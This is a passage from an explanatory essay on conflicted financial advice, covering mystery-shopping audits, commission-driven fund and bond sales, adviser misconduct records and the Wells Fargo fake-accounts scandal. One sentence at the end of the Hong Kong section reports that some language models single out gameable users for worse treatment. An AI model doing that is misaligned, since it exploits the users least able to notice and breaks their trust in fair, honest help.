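Knowing about a rival agent made a difference only with clients who needed term insurance but had heard good things about whole life. With these clients, agents who knew of a rival were about 10 percentage points more likely to include term in the recommendation, though no more likely to recommend term alone. The summary of the 2012 draft nevertheless presents this as evidence that market discipline corrects clients' mistakes. An effect in one group out of four might be luck. It might also occur because contradicting a competitor helps an agent look competent, while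 contradicting the client's friend does not.

Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) left competition out of the summary when they published the study in a journal under the same main title, so the competition result is best treated as a tentative finding from the draft. They kept their findings on dominated products and on catering to mistaken beliefs, along with a test of a rule that made agents disclose some of their commissions. They also gave more prominence to the agents' focus on premiums, and added a survey of agents to examine how much of the bad advice came from the agents' own limited knowledge.

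The draft also reports results from a second city, where all the shoppers asked for as much coverage as possible and said they did not want an investment. Some added that they were fairly familiar with the different types of policy, and others that they did not understand life insurance very well. Agents were 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation when shoppers said they were familiar with the policies. This matches what theory predicts for discerning clients, but the effect was significant only at the 10% level, and agents were no more likely to recommend term insurance alone to these shoppers.

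### Hong Kong: two kinds of firm, and a difference between men and women

The Indian shoppers had to say how much they knew. Most real clients don't, so advisers have to guess, and may base the guess on who the client is. *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* (Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this in Hong Kong in 2018 and 2019. The researchers listed 90 local firms that advised ordinary investors, excluding banks and multinationals, and obtained 463 usable visits to 65 of them.

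Half the shoppers were men and half were women. They all gave the same goal, sum of money and time horizon, but each played a fixed character with high or low risk tolerance, high or low confidence, and a plan either to retire in Hong Kong or possibly to move to Canada. Shoppers playing a confident client, for example, said they usually made their own financial decisions and had come only because a good friend insisted.

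The best portfolio for a client is hard to determine, so the researchers looked for two kinds of advice they consider wrong for everyone. They called advice undiversified if the adviser recommended only individual risky securities, such as shares in two companies. A fund holding many shares can offer the same expected return with less risk, and a client who wants more risk can buy a riskier fund. They called advice home-biased if the adviser recommended only Hong Kong investments.

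Advisers gave undiversified advice in 38% of visits and home-biased advice in 39%. Both are conservative estimates, because the researchers counted the 30% of visits in which the adviser recommended no specific product as free of bad advice. Some of those advisers wanted the client to open an account first. Among visits with a specific recommendation, about 55% ended in undiversified advice.

The undercover clients visited two kinds of firms. Securities firms trade on the Hong Kong exchange themselves and keep the whole commission when a client buys a share. Financial planning firms have to pass the order to a broker and split the commission, but they earn more from fees and from selling other products. Securities firms gave undiversified advice in 41% of visits, compared with 25% at planning firms. This fits the prediction that advisers recommend what pays them more, because buying several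 shares brings in more trading commission than buying one fund.

The difference could also mean that securities firms hire less competent advisers. Bhattacharya and colleagues reply that incompetent advisers would also have given more home-biased advice, but the two kinds of firm gave it at similar rates, 40% and 35%. They argue that they would expect this because both kinds of firm have the same incentive to favor local shares over foreign ones. But by their own description, a securities firm keeps the entire commission on a local share and must split it on a foreign one, while a planning firm splits both. Securities firms should therefore have had the stronger reason to recommend local shares, and it is not clear why they did not do so more often.

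The advice also depended on whether the client was a man or a woman, but only at the planning firms.

| | Undiversified advice to men | Undiversified advice to women | Home-biased advice to men | Home-biased advice to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities firms (388 visits) | 39% | 43% | 36% | 43% |
| Planning firms (75 visits) | 14% | 37% | 24% | 45% |

Men were much less likely to get undiversified advice at a planning firm than at a securities firm, but women benefited little or not at all from choosing a planning firm. At the planning firms, the gap between men and women was widest among clients who seemed confident. Confident women received undiversified advice in about half of their visits, compared with fewer than a fifth for confident men. Among clients who signaled low confidence, the difference was not statistically significant.

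To explain this, the researchers use a model in which an adviser profits from a client who comes back. The adviser's gain from giving bad advice is

(fee + commission) × chance that the client returns − cost of giving bad advice,

where the cost may be a penalty or a guilty conscience. Clients are more likely to return when the advice matches what they seem to want. They are less likely to return if they know enough to recognize it as bad. Catering therefore works best on clients who know little.

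In the second part of their explanation, the researchers assume that people who know a lot about finance don't seek advice, people with moderate knowledge use the cheaper securities firms, and people with little knowledge pay more for a planning firm. They also assume that women know less about finance than men on average, as a 2018 survey of Hong Kong adults had found.

A made-up example shows how these assumptions produce a gap at only one kind of firm. Suppose women's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 80 and men's from 20 to 100. People above 70 need no adviser, people between 40 and 70 use a securities firm, and people below 40 use a planning firm. Men and women at the securities firm then both average 55, so an adviser there learns nothing about a client's knowledge from their sex. At the planning firm, men average 30 and women 20. An adviser there who knows nothing else about a client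 will expect a woman to be less likely than a man to spot bad advice, and will have more to gain by giving it to her.

This would be statistical discrimination, in which advisers judge a person by the average of their group. The researchers consider prejudice against women, or against confident women, an unlikely explanation because it should have appeared at both kinds of firm.

Their explanation is plausible, but it depends on what the advisers believed about their clients' knowledge, which the study did not measure. Prejudice could also be more common at one kind of firm than at the other. The numbers are small as well. At the planning firms, 14 of 38 visits by women and 5 of 37 visits by men ended in undiversified advice, a gap of about nine visits. That gap is 20 percentage points larger than the one at the securities firms, but by a rough calculation the difference has a standard error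 of 11 points, so there is some chance that the two kinds of firm do not differ in how they treat women. The male shoppers were also better educated and wealthier than the female shoppers, and about a third of the men were unmarried, whereas all the women were married. However, adjusting for education, wealth, age and trading experience made the gap larger.

The audit's evidence for catering in general is mixed. Confident clients received undiversified advice about 11 points more often than unconfident ones. But clients who signaled a high tolerance for risk were no more likely to receive undiversified advice than cautious ones, and a plan to retire in Hong Kong raised the likelihood of home-biased advice by only 3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If catering were as strong as it was in India, the retirement plan should have had a larger effect.

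The finding about women would matter beyond finance if it holds up, because average quality can hide very bad advice to a few clients. The planning firms gave better advice than the securities firms overall, and an inspector who looked only at the average, or sent only men, would have missed the problem. Researchers have since found that some language models single out gameable users in a similar way.

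### What counts as unsuitable advice

Regulators and governments run audits too, and their results depend heavily on how they define bad advice. In 2011, the research company Synovate made about 1,200 mystery-shopping visits in 27 countries for the European Commission and judged almost 60% of the advice unsuitable. Anagol and colleagues object that Synovate classed recommendations to buy shares or mutual funds as unsuitable because it considered them too risky. Under standard finance theory, most people should own a diversified portfolio that includes shares.

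A recommendation to buy a diversified international share fund could count as too risky in the European study and as good advice in the Hong Kong one. If the fund were actively managed, it would count as expensive advice in the Boston study. Which judgement is right depends partly on the client, since a share fund is a reasonable place for money needed in 30 years but a poor one for money needed next year. The 60% is therefore not a usable measure of mis-selling unless we know how much of it is advice that many economists would endorse.

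| Audit | Size | What counted against the adviser | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2008 | 284 visits | Encouraging actively managed funds | About 50% |
| India, main experiment | Visits by clients who needed term insurance | Recommending only whole life insurance | 74% |
| Hong Kong, 2018–2019 | 463 visits | Recommending only individual risky securities | 38% |
| European Union, 2011 | About 1,200 visits | Unsuitable advice, including advice judged too risky | Almost 60% |
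| Australia, 2012 | 64 pieces of advice | Failing the regulator's benchmarks | 39% |

These percentages cannot be used to rank the countries. The Indian figure is the easiest to defend, because the researchers could show in rupees that one product was better than the other, and the client had ruled out the usual excuse for selling the worse one. The Australian study, described earlier, used real clients, so the regulator could not control what they told their advisers.

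### Only the first meeting

All three academic audits recorded what an adviser said to a stranger who never bought anything. An adviser might agree with a new client's mistaken view to win their trust, then correct it at the next meeting. Later advice could equally be worse, since a client who already trusts the adviser may be easier to sell to. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that later corrections could explain the gap between men and women in Hong Kong only if advisers corrected themselves more often with women. Even then, the corrections would not explain why women heard worse advice in the first place.

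Because the shoppers did not buy, the audits also cannot measure harm. Some real clients ignore their adviser, and others end up better off even after bad advice, if they would otherwise have done nothing. Anagol and colleagues quote a magazine writer who said in 1906 that men do not insure themselves of their own free will and "must be clubbed into it". An overpriced policy still protects a family better than no policy, but auditors count it against the agent and give no credit for persuading the client to buy insurance at all.

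The shoppers might also have been unconvincing or reported inaccurately what they heard, and the researchers took steps to guard against this. In India, they paid an insurance agent to check, without the shoppers' knowledge, that those who visited kept to the script. In Hong Kong, the shoppers filled in a questionnaire within a day of each visit, and the researchers discarded six visits in which the adviser seemed to remember an earlier shopper, along with the visits just before them. They could do less about firms that wouldn't advise the shoppers. Of 594 planned visits in Hong Kong, 187 failed because the firm gave no recommendations, wanted a referral or insisted that the client open an account.

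The most serious limit of the three audits is that none of them varied advisers' pay. The researchers randomly assigned the clients' needs, beliefs and personalities, but the Boston advisers who owed a fiduciary duty had chosen that kind of work. In India, nearly all the comparisons are between clients of agents who lived on commission, with no salaried agents for comparison. Hong Kong comes closest because it had two kinds of firm, but those firms also differed in their fees, services and clients. The audits therefore show that advisers on commission often gave bad advice and adjusted it to the client, but not how much better the same advisers would have done if they had been paid differently.

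## What sales and complaint records show

Unlike the undercover audits, sales records cover real purchases, and some show how much the seller earned on each product. But researchers have to infer from the purchases alone why advisers recommended what they did.

### Mutual funds that paid brokers more

Many American mutual funds charge a front load, a fee that investors pay when they buy. The fund company keeps part of the load and passes the rest to the broker who made the sale. In *What Do Consumers' Fund Flows Maximize?*, Christoffersen, Evans and Musto (2013) used reports that funds file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to examine whether the brokers' share affected sales between 1993 and 2009. At funds that relied on independent brokers, investors paid an average load of 2.77%, and the brokers received 2.30%.

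Funds that pay brokers more may differ from other funds in ways that also affect sales. The researchers therefore predicted each fund's payment to brokers from its total load, size, type, recent returns and several other characteristics, which explained 87% of the variation in payments. They then checked whether funds that paid more than predicted also sold more. Because they held the total load constant, this in effect compared funds that cost an investor the same to buy but gave brokers different shares of the money.

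Brokers sold more of the funds that paid them more. At a fund of median size, with $182 million in assets, paying brokers an extra half a percentage point cost about $5,000 a month and was associated with about $34,000 in extra sales, or $6.71 for each extra dollar paid. At funds that relied on independent brokers, each extra dollar was associated with $14.20 in sales. Higher pay did not raise sales at funds that relied on the fund company's own sales force, which had few rival products to offer. This fits the prediction that advice depends on differences in commission between the products an adviser could sell.

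The funds that paid more also did worse afterwards. For each percentage point that a fund paid independent brokers above the amount predicted from its characteristics, its return over the next year was about half a point lower than that of similar funds. Christoffersen and colleagues apply this estimate to the whole average payment of 2.3% and get a loss of 1.13 points a year. That is probably too high, because the estimate comes only from differences between actual and predicted payments, which by a rough calculation are typically about 0.65 points in either direction. A fund that overpaid by this much would return about 0.3 points less in the first year, or about $32 on a $10,000 investment, in addition to the load.

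Some fund managers also share their own revenue with brokers. A typical agreement pays the broker 0.25% of the purchase, then 0.05% a year for as long as the client stays. The annual payment works like a trail fee. These payments also attracted money, but they did not significantly predict poor returns once the researchers accounted for the payments from loads. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that brokers choose more carefully when their income depends on how the investment performs.

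The evidence for this is weak. One percentage point of revenue sharing and one of load payment were each associated with a fall in returns of about 1.1 percentage points. The only difference was that the revenue-sharing estimate was less precise. The incentive is also tiny. If a client's $10,000 grows by 10%, the broker's annual payment rises from $5.00 to $5.50.

A more general doubt is that funds that pay brokers well may also advertise more, which the researchers could not fully rule out.

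### The worse of two identical bonds

Egan avoided most of these problems by studying bonds like the JPMorgan pair. The 2014 draft covers 3,066 such bonds, of which 142 belonged to sets in which one bond was better than another. The bonds in each set were issued by the same bank on the same day, with the same price and repayment terms, and differed only in interest and commission. On average, the worse bonds paid 1.60 percentage points less interest and earned brokers 1.12 percentage points more in commission, and investors bought 16% more of them. The JPMorgan pair, with its tenfold difference in sales, was an extreme case.

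The bank paid these commissions, so a client had no reason to care how large they were, whereas a front load comes out of the investor's money and so affects the client's choice as well as the broker's. If clients had come across the bonds at random, the better ones should have sold more, because some people who first saw the worse bond would have kept looking. The worse bonds sold more, which suggests that somebody was steering the clients.

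Within the sets, each extra percentage point of commission was associated with about $142,000 more in sales, though this estimate was significant only at the 10% level. The average issue of this type of bond was $1.64 million. Across all 3,066 bonds, the estimate was about $447,000 and much more precise, but that comparison includes bonds that differed in other ways.

Egan's data show the total sales of each bond, not the choices of individual brokers. Some firms may have offered only the worse bond. Their brokers could then have sold it without knowing about the better one, and the commission would have influenced whoever chose the firm's products. The buyers were also not especially poor or inexperienced. The Royal Bank of Canada, one of the main issuers, considered the bonds suitable for people whose income and liquid assets each exceeded $100,000.

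Egan also estimated what the steering cost clients, using a model of how they search for bonds. According to asset manager Alpha Architect's (2020) summary of the published paper, clients' returns would rise by 0.95 to 1.20 percentage points if brokers had to show them the best available bonds. Returns would rise by 0.05 to 0.21 percentage points if clients searched at random without a broker, so on these estimates the brokers' help in choosing between bonds slightly lowered clients' returns. The estimates leave out any help the brokers gave with other decisions, such as how much to save.

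### Misconduct and rehiring

Selling the worse bond was legal. The best source on conduct that clients, employers or regulators objected to is BrokerCheck, a public database run by FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used it to follow 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted settled customer disputes, regulatory and criminal offenses, and dismissals for cause as misconduct, but left out other records, such as personal bankruptcies.

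Among the advisers, 7.28% had a record of misconduct, and about a third of them were repeat offenders. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues at the same firm. The median settlement was $40,000. In an update, *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (2024), Egan, Matvos and Seru put the share with a serious record at about one in fifteen.

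Firms punished misconduct, but other firms partly undid the punishment by hiring dismissed advisers. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after an offense, and 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, so roughly 72 of every 100 offenders kept their jobs or soon had new ones. Those who moved took a pay cut of about 10%, and they tended to join firms that already employed more offenders and were less likely to dismiss anyone for a new offense. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer had a record of misconduct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at Goldman Sachs.

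Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary investors, and in counties where people were older, richer and less educated. Egan and colleagues conclude that some firms specialize in clients who don't know that the records exist or how to read them. This fits the prediction that the least discerning clients get the worst advice, although county averages are weak evidence about the particular people who lost money.

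In a study of individual clients in Germany, *Do Seemingly Smarter Consumers Get Better Advice?*, Bucher-Koenen and Koenen (2015) model an adviser who earns a commission only if the client accepts the advice. Clients who know more can find a good product themselves, so the adviser has to offer them something better. But the adviser cannot observe what clients know and has to judge by appearances. Using survey data on clients' actual financial knowledge, the characteristics an adviser could observe, and whether clients had followed the advice, the researchers inferred that women and people without higher education received worse advice. The evidence is indirect because the survey did not record the advice itself, but the result agrees with the audit of planning firms in Hong Kong.

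Publicity may discourage firms from employing offenders. The 2016 paper named the 20 firms with the highest rates of misconduct. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (2024), Egan said that the share of advisers at those firms with misconduct records later fell from 12.3% to 11%, while it hardly changed at the next 20, unnamed firms. One of the named firms said it was getting rid of repeat offenders. Because many dismissed advisers find new jobs, some of the improvement may reflect offenders moving to other firms.

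These records are weaker evidence about the effects of pay than the fund and bond data. Firms that charged commissions had more misconduct than firms that charged according to performance, but so did firms that charged a percentage of clients' assets. Repeat offending and rehiring followed similar patterns among advisers with a fiduciary duty. The 7% also doesn't measure how many advisers give bad advice, because a client has to notice a loss, blame the adviser and complain. Someone who bought the 9% bond without hearing of the 11.25% one would have had no reason to complain. But a firm may also settle a weak complaint because fighting it would cost more.

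### Advisers who believe in what they sell

The Canadian advisers whom Linnainmaa and colleagues studied invested their own money no better than their clients' money, even after leaving the industry. If commissions had led them to recommend funds they knew to be poor, we would expect them to have invested their own money better.

Other evidence suggests that advisers pass on their own opinions. In *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, a review of the research, Reuter and Schoar (2024) describe a study by Foerster and colleagues of more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and 800,000 clients. The identity of a client's adviser predicted how much the client invested in risky assets far better than the client's income, wealth, occupation and tolerance for risk did. The share of risky assets was 20 percentage points higher with an adviser at the 75th percentile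 than with one at the 25th. The results were similar for clients who had changed advisers for reasons unrelated to their investments. Each adviser seems to have given nearly all their clients much the same portfolio. In India, Anagol and colleagues surveyed 32 insurance agents and found that the agents themselves probably misjudged the value of whole life insurance compared with term insurance.

Sincere belief could explain why advisers in Boston recommended actively managed funds, but no theory of investing would justify choosing 9% interest over 11.25% on the same terms. Belief also does not explain why independent brokers sold more of the funds that paid them a larger share of the load, unless the pay influenced their beliefs. In a 1967 speech quoted by Christoffersen and colleagues, Manuel Cohen, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that differences in pay might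 influence salesmen's judgement "even subconsciously".

Pay can also produce bad advice without changing anyone's opinion, by determining who stays in the job. Suppose half of new advisers believe in actively managed funds and half in index funds, and they all recommend what they believe in. Each attracts $5 million in savings. If active funds pay the adviser 1% a year and index funds pay 0.1%, the believers in active funds earn $50,000 a year and the others $5,000. Within a few years, nearly all the advisers who favor index funds will have left.

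Clients will then hear honest people praise expensive funds wherever they go. A researcher looking for advisers who recommend products they privately think are bad would find none, even though equal pay would have kept advisers with both opinions in the profession. Punishing dishonesty would not help, because the advisers believe what they say. Changing how they are paid would gradually improve the advice, as advisers with other opinions joined or stayed.

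Nobody has measured how much of the bad advice in Canada comes from this kind of selection. People might also believe in active funds because of what they learned in training, or because most investors do.

### Whether conflicted advice still helps

An adviser can give biased advice and still leave a client better off. Reuter and Schoar point out that measuring harm requires knowing what the client would have done without the adviser. Comparing the client's portfolio with an ideal one, or with that of someone who invests without help, can exaggerate the harm, because people who seek advice often know less about investing.

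Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny's "Money Doctors" (2015) offers the best-known argument for such advice. In their model, some people are too anxious to buy shares on their own, as a patient may be too anxious to start a treatment without a doctor. A trusted adviser gives them the confidence to do it. Suppose a client would otherwise leave $10,000 in a money market fund, a cash-like investment that pays 2%. An adviser persuades the client to buy a share fund with an expected return of 7% and charges 2% a year. The client can then expect $500 a year after the fee, instead of $200. A cheap index fund would be better still, but this client would never buy one alone. The gain is worth less than the extra $300 because the client takes on more risk, and the model leaves out conflicts of interest.

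There is some evidence that trust makes people willing to invest. After Bernard Madoff's investment fraud came to light in 2008, people in the American communities it had hit hardest were more likely to move money from investment advisers into bank savings accounts. But trust also makes clients more profitable for the firms advising them. In a study of 328 German bank clients, those who relied more on their advisers traded more, bought more of the products with extra sales incentives, and earned the bank more revenue. Reuter and Schoar note that these clients would have had to invest very badly on their own for the advice to have helped them.

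Chalmers and Reuter came closer to measuring what clients would have done without a broker. They studied a retirement plan for employees of Oregon's public universities. Members could choose between several providers, but only one offered meetings with brokers. Younger, lower-paid and less educated members were the most likely to want a broker. Among such members, those who used one took much more investment risk. When the stock market rose or fell by 10%, their savings moved about 5 percentage points more than those of similar members without a broker, many of whom had left their money in the plan's default money market fund. The brokers also put clients into more expensive funds, but at least they got them to invest in shares, much as "Money Doctors" would predict.

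The plan later stopped offering the brokers to new members, and one of the remaining providers introduced a target date fund as its default. These funds hold a mix of shares and bonds and shift towards bonds as retirement approaches. The kinds of people who had previously chosen brokers now tended to choose target date funds. Chalmers and Reuter compared the portfolios of the brokers' clients with target date funds for people of the same age. They found that the funds had similar levels of risk but significantly higher returns, after fees and adjusted for risk. The brokers' advice was therefore arguably better than leaving the money in cash, but worse than a simple default that required no advice.

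Advisers can help in other ways too. American brokers seem to help their clients avoid some taxes, and Dutch clients with advisers held more diversified portfolios than those without. A Swiss study compared trades suggested by an adviser with trades the same clients made on their own. The suggested trades improved diversification but earned less for the clients and more for the bank. Because both kinds of trade came from the same clients, differences between people who do and don't seek advice cannot explain the result.

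It is doubtful that clients know roughly what advice costs them and how they would manage without it, given how bad the Australian clients were at judging the advice they received. This weakens the argument, made by some economists, that clients must benefit from advice or they would stop paying for it. The argument would be hard to extend to outright misconduct, since Reuter and Schoar find it difficult to imagine a client for whom being cheated is better than investing without help.

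### Separating pay, belief and demand

Advisers may recommend expensive funds because those funds pay advisers more, because they believe in the funds, or because clients ask for them. Ordinary sales records look the same in all three cases, but the explanations predict different results in a few situations.

| What researchers can observe | If pay drives the advice | If the adviser's belief drives it | If the client's wishes drive it |
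|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of bonds that differ only in interest and commission | The worse bond can sell more | The better bond sells more | The better bond sells more |
| The adviser's own investments | Better than the clients' | Similar to the clients' | No particular similarity |
| A client's portfolio after a change of adviser, with pay unchanged | Little change | It moves towards the new adviser's opinions | Little change |
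| Sales of a fund after its commission changes, with the same adviser and client | They follow the commission | No change | No change |

The bond sales suggest that pay influences what advisers recommend, while the advisers' own investments and the portfolios of clients who changed advisers suggest that belief does. In *The Effect of Advisors' Incentives on Clients' Investments*, Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2020) found that when commissions changed at a Spanish investment firm, clients' money moved toward the products that paid advisers more. These results are compatible, since belief may explain why advisers generally prefer expensive funds, while pay affects which of the available products they sell.

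It is harder to tell from purchase records what clients wanted. For example, few people buy index funds through American brokers. This may be because brokers earn little from these funds, or because brokers' clients want funds that try to beat the market.

The table also presents pay and belief as alternatives, but in the example of the 100 advisers, pay influenced which beliefs survived by affecting which advisers stayed in the profession. Researchers would miss this effect if they only tracked the same advisers before and after a change in commission. They would have to follow a whole profession for long enough to see who leaves and who replaces them.

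## What investigations of bank sales quotas found

Sales records rarely show what a manager said to an employee who had missed a target, but after a scandal, investigators can read emails and personnel files and question the people involved. The fullest account of this kind concerns Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, whose branch employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), prepared by four of the bank's independent directors with help from the law firm Shearman & Sterling, draws on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents.

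These directors were investigating a failure that occurred under their own oversight. One of them chaired the board's Risk Committee, according to a California State Assembly paper. Bloxham (2017) complained in *Fortune*, in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, that the report ignored the board's central role. Carrie Tolstedt, who headed the branch network and is the person the report blames most, declined to be interviewed, and her lawyers rejected the findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017). The directors' claims of ignorance therefore deserve more doubt than their account of the branches, which several executives later confirmed under oath.

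### Goals that most branches could not meet

Customers who held several products were more profitable, so Wells Fargo pushed its branches to sell existing customers more checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards. This is called cross-selling. At the end of 2013 the bank reported 6.16 products per household.

Tolstedt's team set the yearly goals and divided them among regions and branches. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because the team expected only half the regions to meet them. Employees could check their scorecards daily, and managers received "Motivator" reports that ranked districts against each other. In Los Angeles, district managers in costumes formed a gauntlet and had each manager run through it to a whiteboard and report a sales figure. Managers in Arizona phoned branches several times a day.

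According to Tayan, in *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal*, a branch that missed its daily target had to make up the shortfall the next day. If a branch had a daily goal of 50 and sold 45 every day from Monday, its goal would be 55 on Tuesday, 60 on Wednesday and 70 by Friday. Under an ordinary quota, someone who has fallen hopelessly behind can stop trying until the next period, but carrying the shortfall forward removes that relief.

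The yearly goals had a similar flaw, which regional managers pointed out at the time. Each year's goal built on the previous year's sales, including what the managers called "junk" accounts. If customers at a branch want 1,000 products a year and the goal rises from that level by 10% annually, the branch must sell 100 unwanted products in the first year and more than 600 in the fifth.

### The bonus or the threat

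The bonuses were small. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter. An average of 11 brought $500, and 13 brought $800. Over the roughly 63 working days in a quarter, going from nine to 13 a day meant about 250 more sales for $550, or about $2.20 each. Bankers could earn other bonuses for daily profit and customer experience, but Tayan puts the maximum for meeting sales and service targets at 15 to 20% of salary for personal bankers and 3% for tellers. A teller on $12 an hour, the wage Senator Elizabeth Warren mentioned when questioning the chief executive, would have earned at most $750 a year extra, and would have lost more than eight years' worth of those maximum bonuses by being out of work for three months.

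Shearman & Sterling reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had been fired or had resigned over sales misconduct. The employees often blamed pressure to sell and seldom mentioned bonuses. The directors acknowledge that fear is a more sympathetic excuse than greed, but the bank's own investigators had already concluded in 2004 that employees cheated because they were afraid of losing their jobs. In 2012 a team led by the human resources department reported that some managers rated employees on sales alone, which made the employees afraid of being fired.

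Nobody established how many people Wells Fargo dismissed for missing their goals. Witnesses said it happened at times, and two recalled an instruction to stop, given in around 2013 or 2014. But the threat of dismissal can work even if managers rarely carry it out, especially when colleagues talk about the few cases they know of.

The bonuses did play some part. The *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, quotes an executive who had read 19 employee complaints in 2016 and thought at least half involved "both pressure and greed". Sales also made up a third of the bonus requirements for district managers and 20 to 25% for more senior managers, so the people who applied the pressure were paid for its results.

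For tellers, the threat almost certainly mattered more than the bonus. We can't tell from this case how much more, because the bank changed its goals, bonuses and monitoring at around the same time. Economists have run experiments that change only the bonus and so can measure its effect.

### From unneeded products to invented consent

The mildest abuse was selling people products they did not need. Some Arizona managers taught their staff to open several accounts for the same customer on the same day. Other employees misled customers, for instance by presenting a debit card as part of an account. Many opened accounts for relatives. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21.

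Somebody agreed to the sale in each of these cases, but employees also opened accounts and ordered cards without customers' knowledge, sometimes forging signatures. The bank paid for a record of consent, and an employee could create that record without the customer. Allegations of selling without consent made up 39% of all sales misconduct allegations between 2008 and early 2016.

The share of new Wells Fargo accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. The bank tried to discourage empty accounts by setting quality thresholds, and at one stage bankers got credit only for accounts with at least $100 in them. Some employees responded by moving a customer's money into the new account without permission, or by depositing their own money and taking it out again. The bank called this simulated funding. Its consultants later identified about 1.5 million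 deposit accounts, opened between 2011 and 2015, that might have involved it.

The amount of abuse grew over time. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, nearly tripling per employee. Some of this increase could reflect more willingness to report colleagues, but the fall in funded accounts over much of the same period did not depend on reports. The records do not show individual employees progressing from one abuse to the next, and staff at a Colorado branch were already issuing debit cards without consent in 2002.

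The timing also fits the prediction that abuse clusters around thresholds. Every January the bank ran a sales campaign with higher daily targets, and some bankers prepared for it by holding back accounts that customers had requested in December. From 2008 on, customers put money into a smaller share of new accounts in January than in the average month.

Managers often promoted the best sellers, who took their techniques to other branches. At least 30% of the staff left each year between 2011 and 2015. The directors don't say how many left because they disliked the selling, but enough did that the bank included them in a later rehiring program. The pay system may have affected who stayed as well as how they behaved, as with the financial advisers who believe in expensive funds.

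### Hiding unhappy customers from the survey

Wells Fargo measured sales and also surveyed customers about the service. Part of bankers' bonuses rewarded customer satisfaction, through a customer experience score called "11 Ways to WOW!"

Some employees raised their scores by keeping the survey from unhappy customers. If a customer might give less than a perfect score, they replaced the customer's phone number with a false one or entered their own email address instead of the customer's. One branch manager did this and told staff to do the same, and at least 192 customer phone numbers disappeared from the records.

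Suppose a banker has 100 customers, and 80 would give the top score. If the bank can reach everyone, the banker scores 80%. If the banker correctly guesses 15 of the other 20 and changes their phone numbers so the bank can't reach them, the score rises to 80 out of 85, or 94%, without better service or any flattery.

Many employees changed customers' phone numbers. In a 2013–14 investigation that began in Southern California, the bank dismissed 230 people, about 70% of them for changing phone numbers and 30% for simulated funding. The investigation looked only at employees with at least 50 suspicious phone number changes in three months, so it would have missed someone who made 40.

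John Stumpf, then chief executive, found these cases reassuring. In a May 2015 email he wrote that about two-thirds of the employees dismissed for gaming had only gamed the monitoring, for example by changing phone numbers, and that nobody was forcing products on customers. But he based this second claim partly on the same monitoring. The directors say he relied on good customer surveys when he should have been questioning the sales model, and that the same surveys strengthened Tolstedt's reputation. They do not estimate how much the false phone numbers raised the survey scores, so the true results may still have been fairly good. Many customers with an unwanted account did not know they had one, and could honestly have praised the service.

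After the scandal, Wells Fargo abolished its sales goals, raised base pay and tied bonuses to customer experience and retention. This moved it from paying for customers' consent towards paying for their satisfaction, a measure employees had already learned to distort. The bank also began automatically emailing customers to confirm each new account, a sensible check that an employee can defeat by entering a false email address. It also planned to use independent mystery shoppers as part of 15,000 to 20,000 branch visits a year. That check is harder to evade because employees do not choose who is asked.

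### Why the existing controls failed

Wells Fargo had banned most of this in writing. Its handbook listed opening multiple accounts to increase bonuses as a violation, and the bank had ethics training and a hotline. But managers saw missed goals the same day, while a false account might never be discovered. The OCC alleged that the bank had better tools for finding employees who missed their goals than for finding those who cheated. An employee who complained to Tolstedt in 2012 said that staff faced dismissal for missing the goals and also for being caught cheating to meet them.

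The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for cheating between January 2011 and March 2016, and its leaders took this as evidence that the system worked. When Stumpf learned in 2013 that the branch network was dismissing about 1% of its staff each year for sales violations, he concluded that the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. But the 1% included only employees the bank had caught, and they were different people each year.

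Wells Fargo's auditors reasoned similarly. In December 2013 they rated the detection of sales violations "Effective", and were comfortable with that because the bank had identified and dismissed the offenders. By that reasoning, a rise in dismissals could never count against the sales goals. The auditors also judged, mainly from reading the bonus plans, that measures of service and quality balanced them adequately. They did not ask bankers how the plans worked in practice.

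The harm was hard to see in the figures executives watched. The bank usually closed empty accounts within 60 to 90 days, and most never incurred a fee. Tayan reports that of up to 2 million suspect accounts, about 115,000 had incurred fees, totaling $2.6 million. Removing every suspect account and card would have lowered the reported number of products per household by no more than 0.04. Until 2015, many at the bank thought the cheating exploited the bonus system but didn't harm customers. But the OCC counted at least 5,000 customer complaints about missing consent between December 2013 and September 2015.

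In May 2015, after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued Wells Fargo, the board's Risk Committee asked how many employees the bank had dismissed. A draft answer put the figure at about 1% a year. Somebody removed that figure during a conference call, and everyone Shearman & Sterling interviewed about the call said they could not remember why. The committee heard only about the 230 dismissals from one investigation. The bank's internal count was 1,229 dismissals and resignations for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014, which together are about 11 times the number the committee heard. The directors say they learned of the 5,300 dismissals only when the bank settled with regulators in September 2016.

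The board was misled, but it had other warnings and could have asked the question earlier. Papers for its audit committee had mentioned sales "gaming" since at least 2002, though never as a major risk, and the *Los Angeles Times* had described the pressure in 2013.

Recorded violations fell after 2013, perhaps partly because the bank paused its active monitoring for a few months from late that year, when executives became alarmed by the number of dismissals. The rise in the share of funded accounts, to above 95% by 2016, is better evidence of a real improvement. The bank had lowered its goals slightly by then, but it had also tightened its checks, so the lower goals cannot explain all of the improvement.

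### Penalties up to 2026

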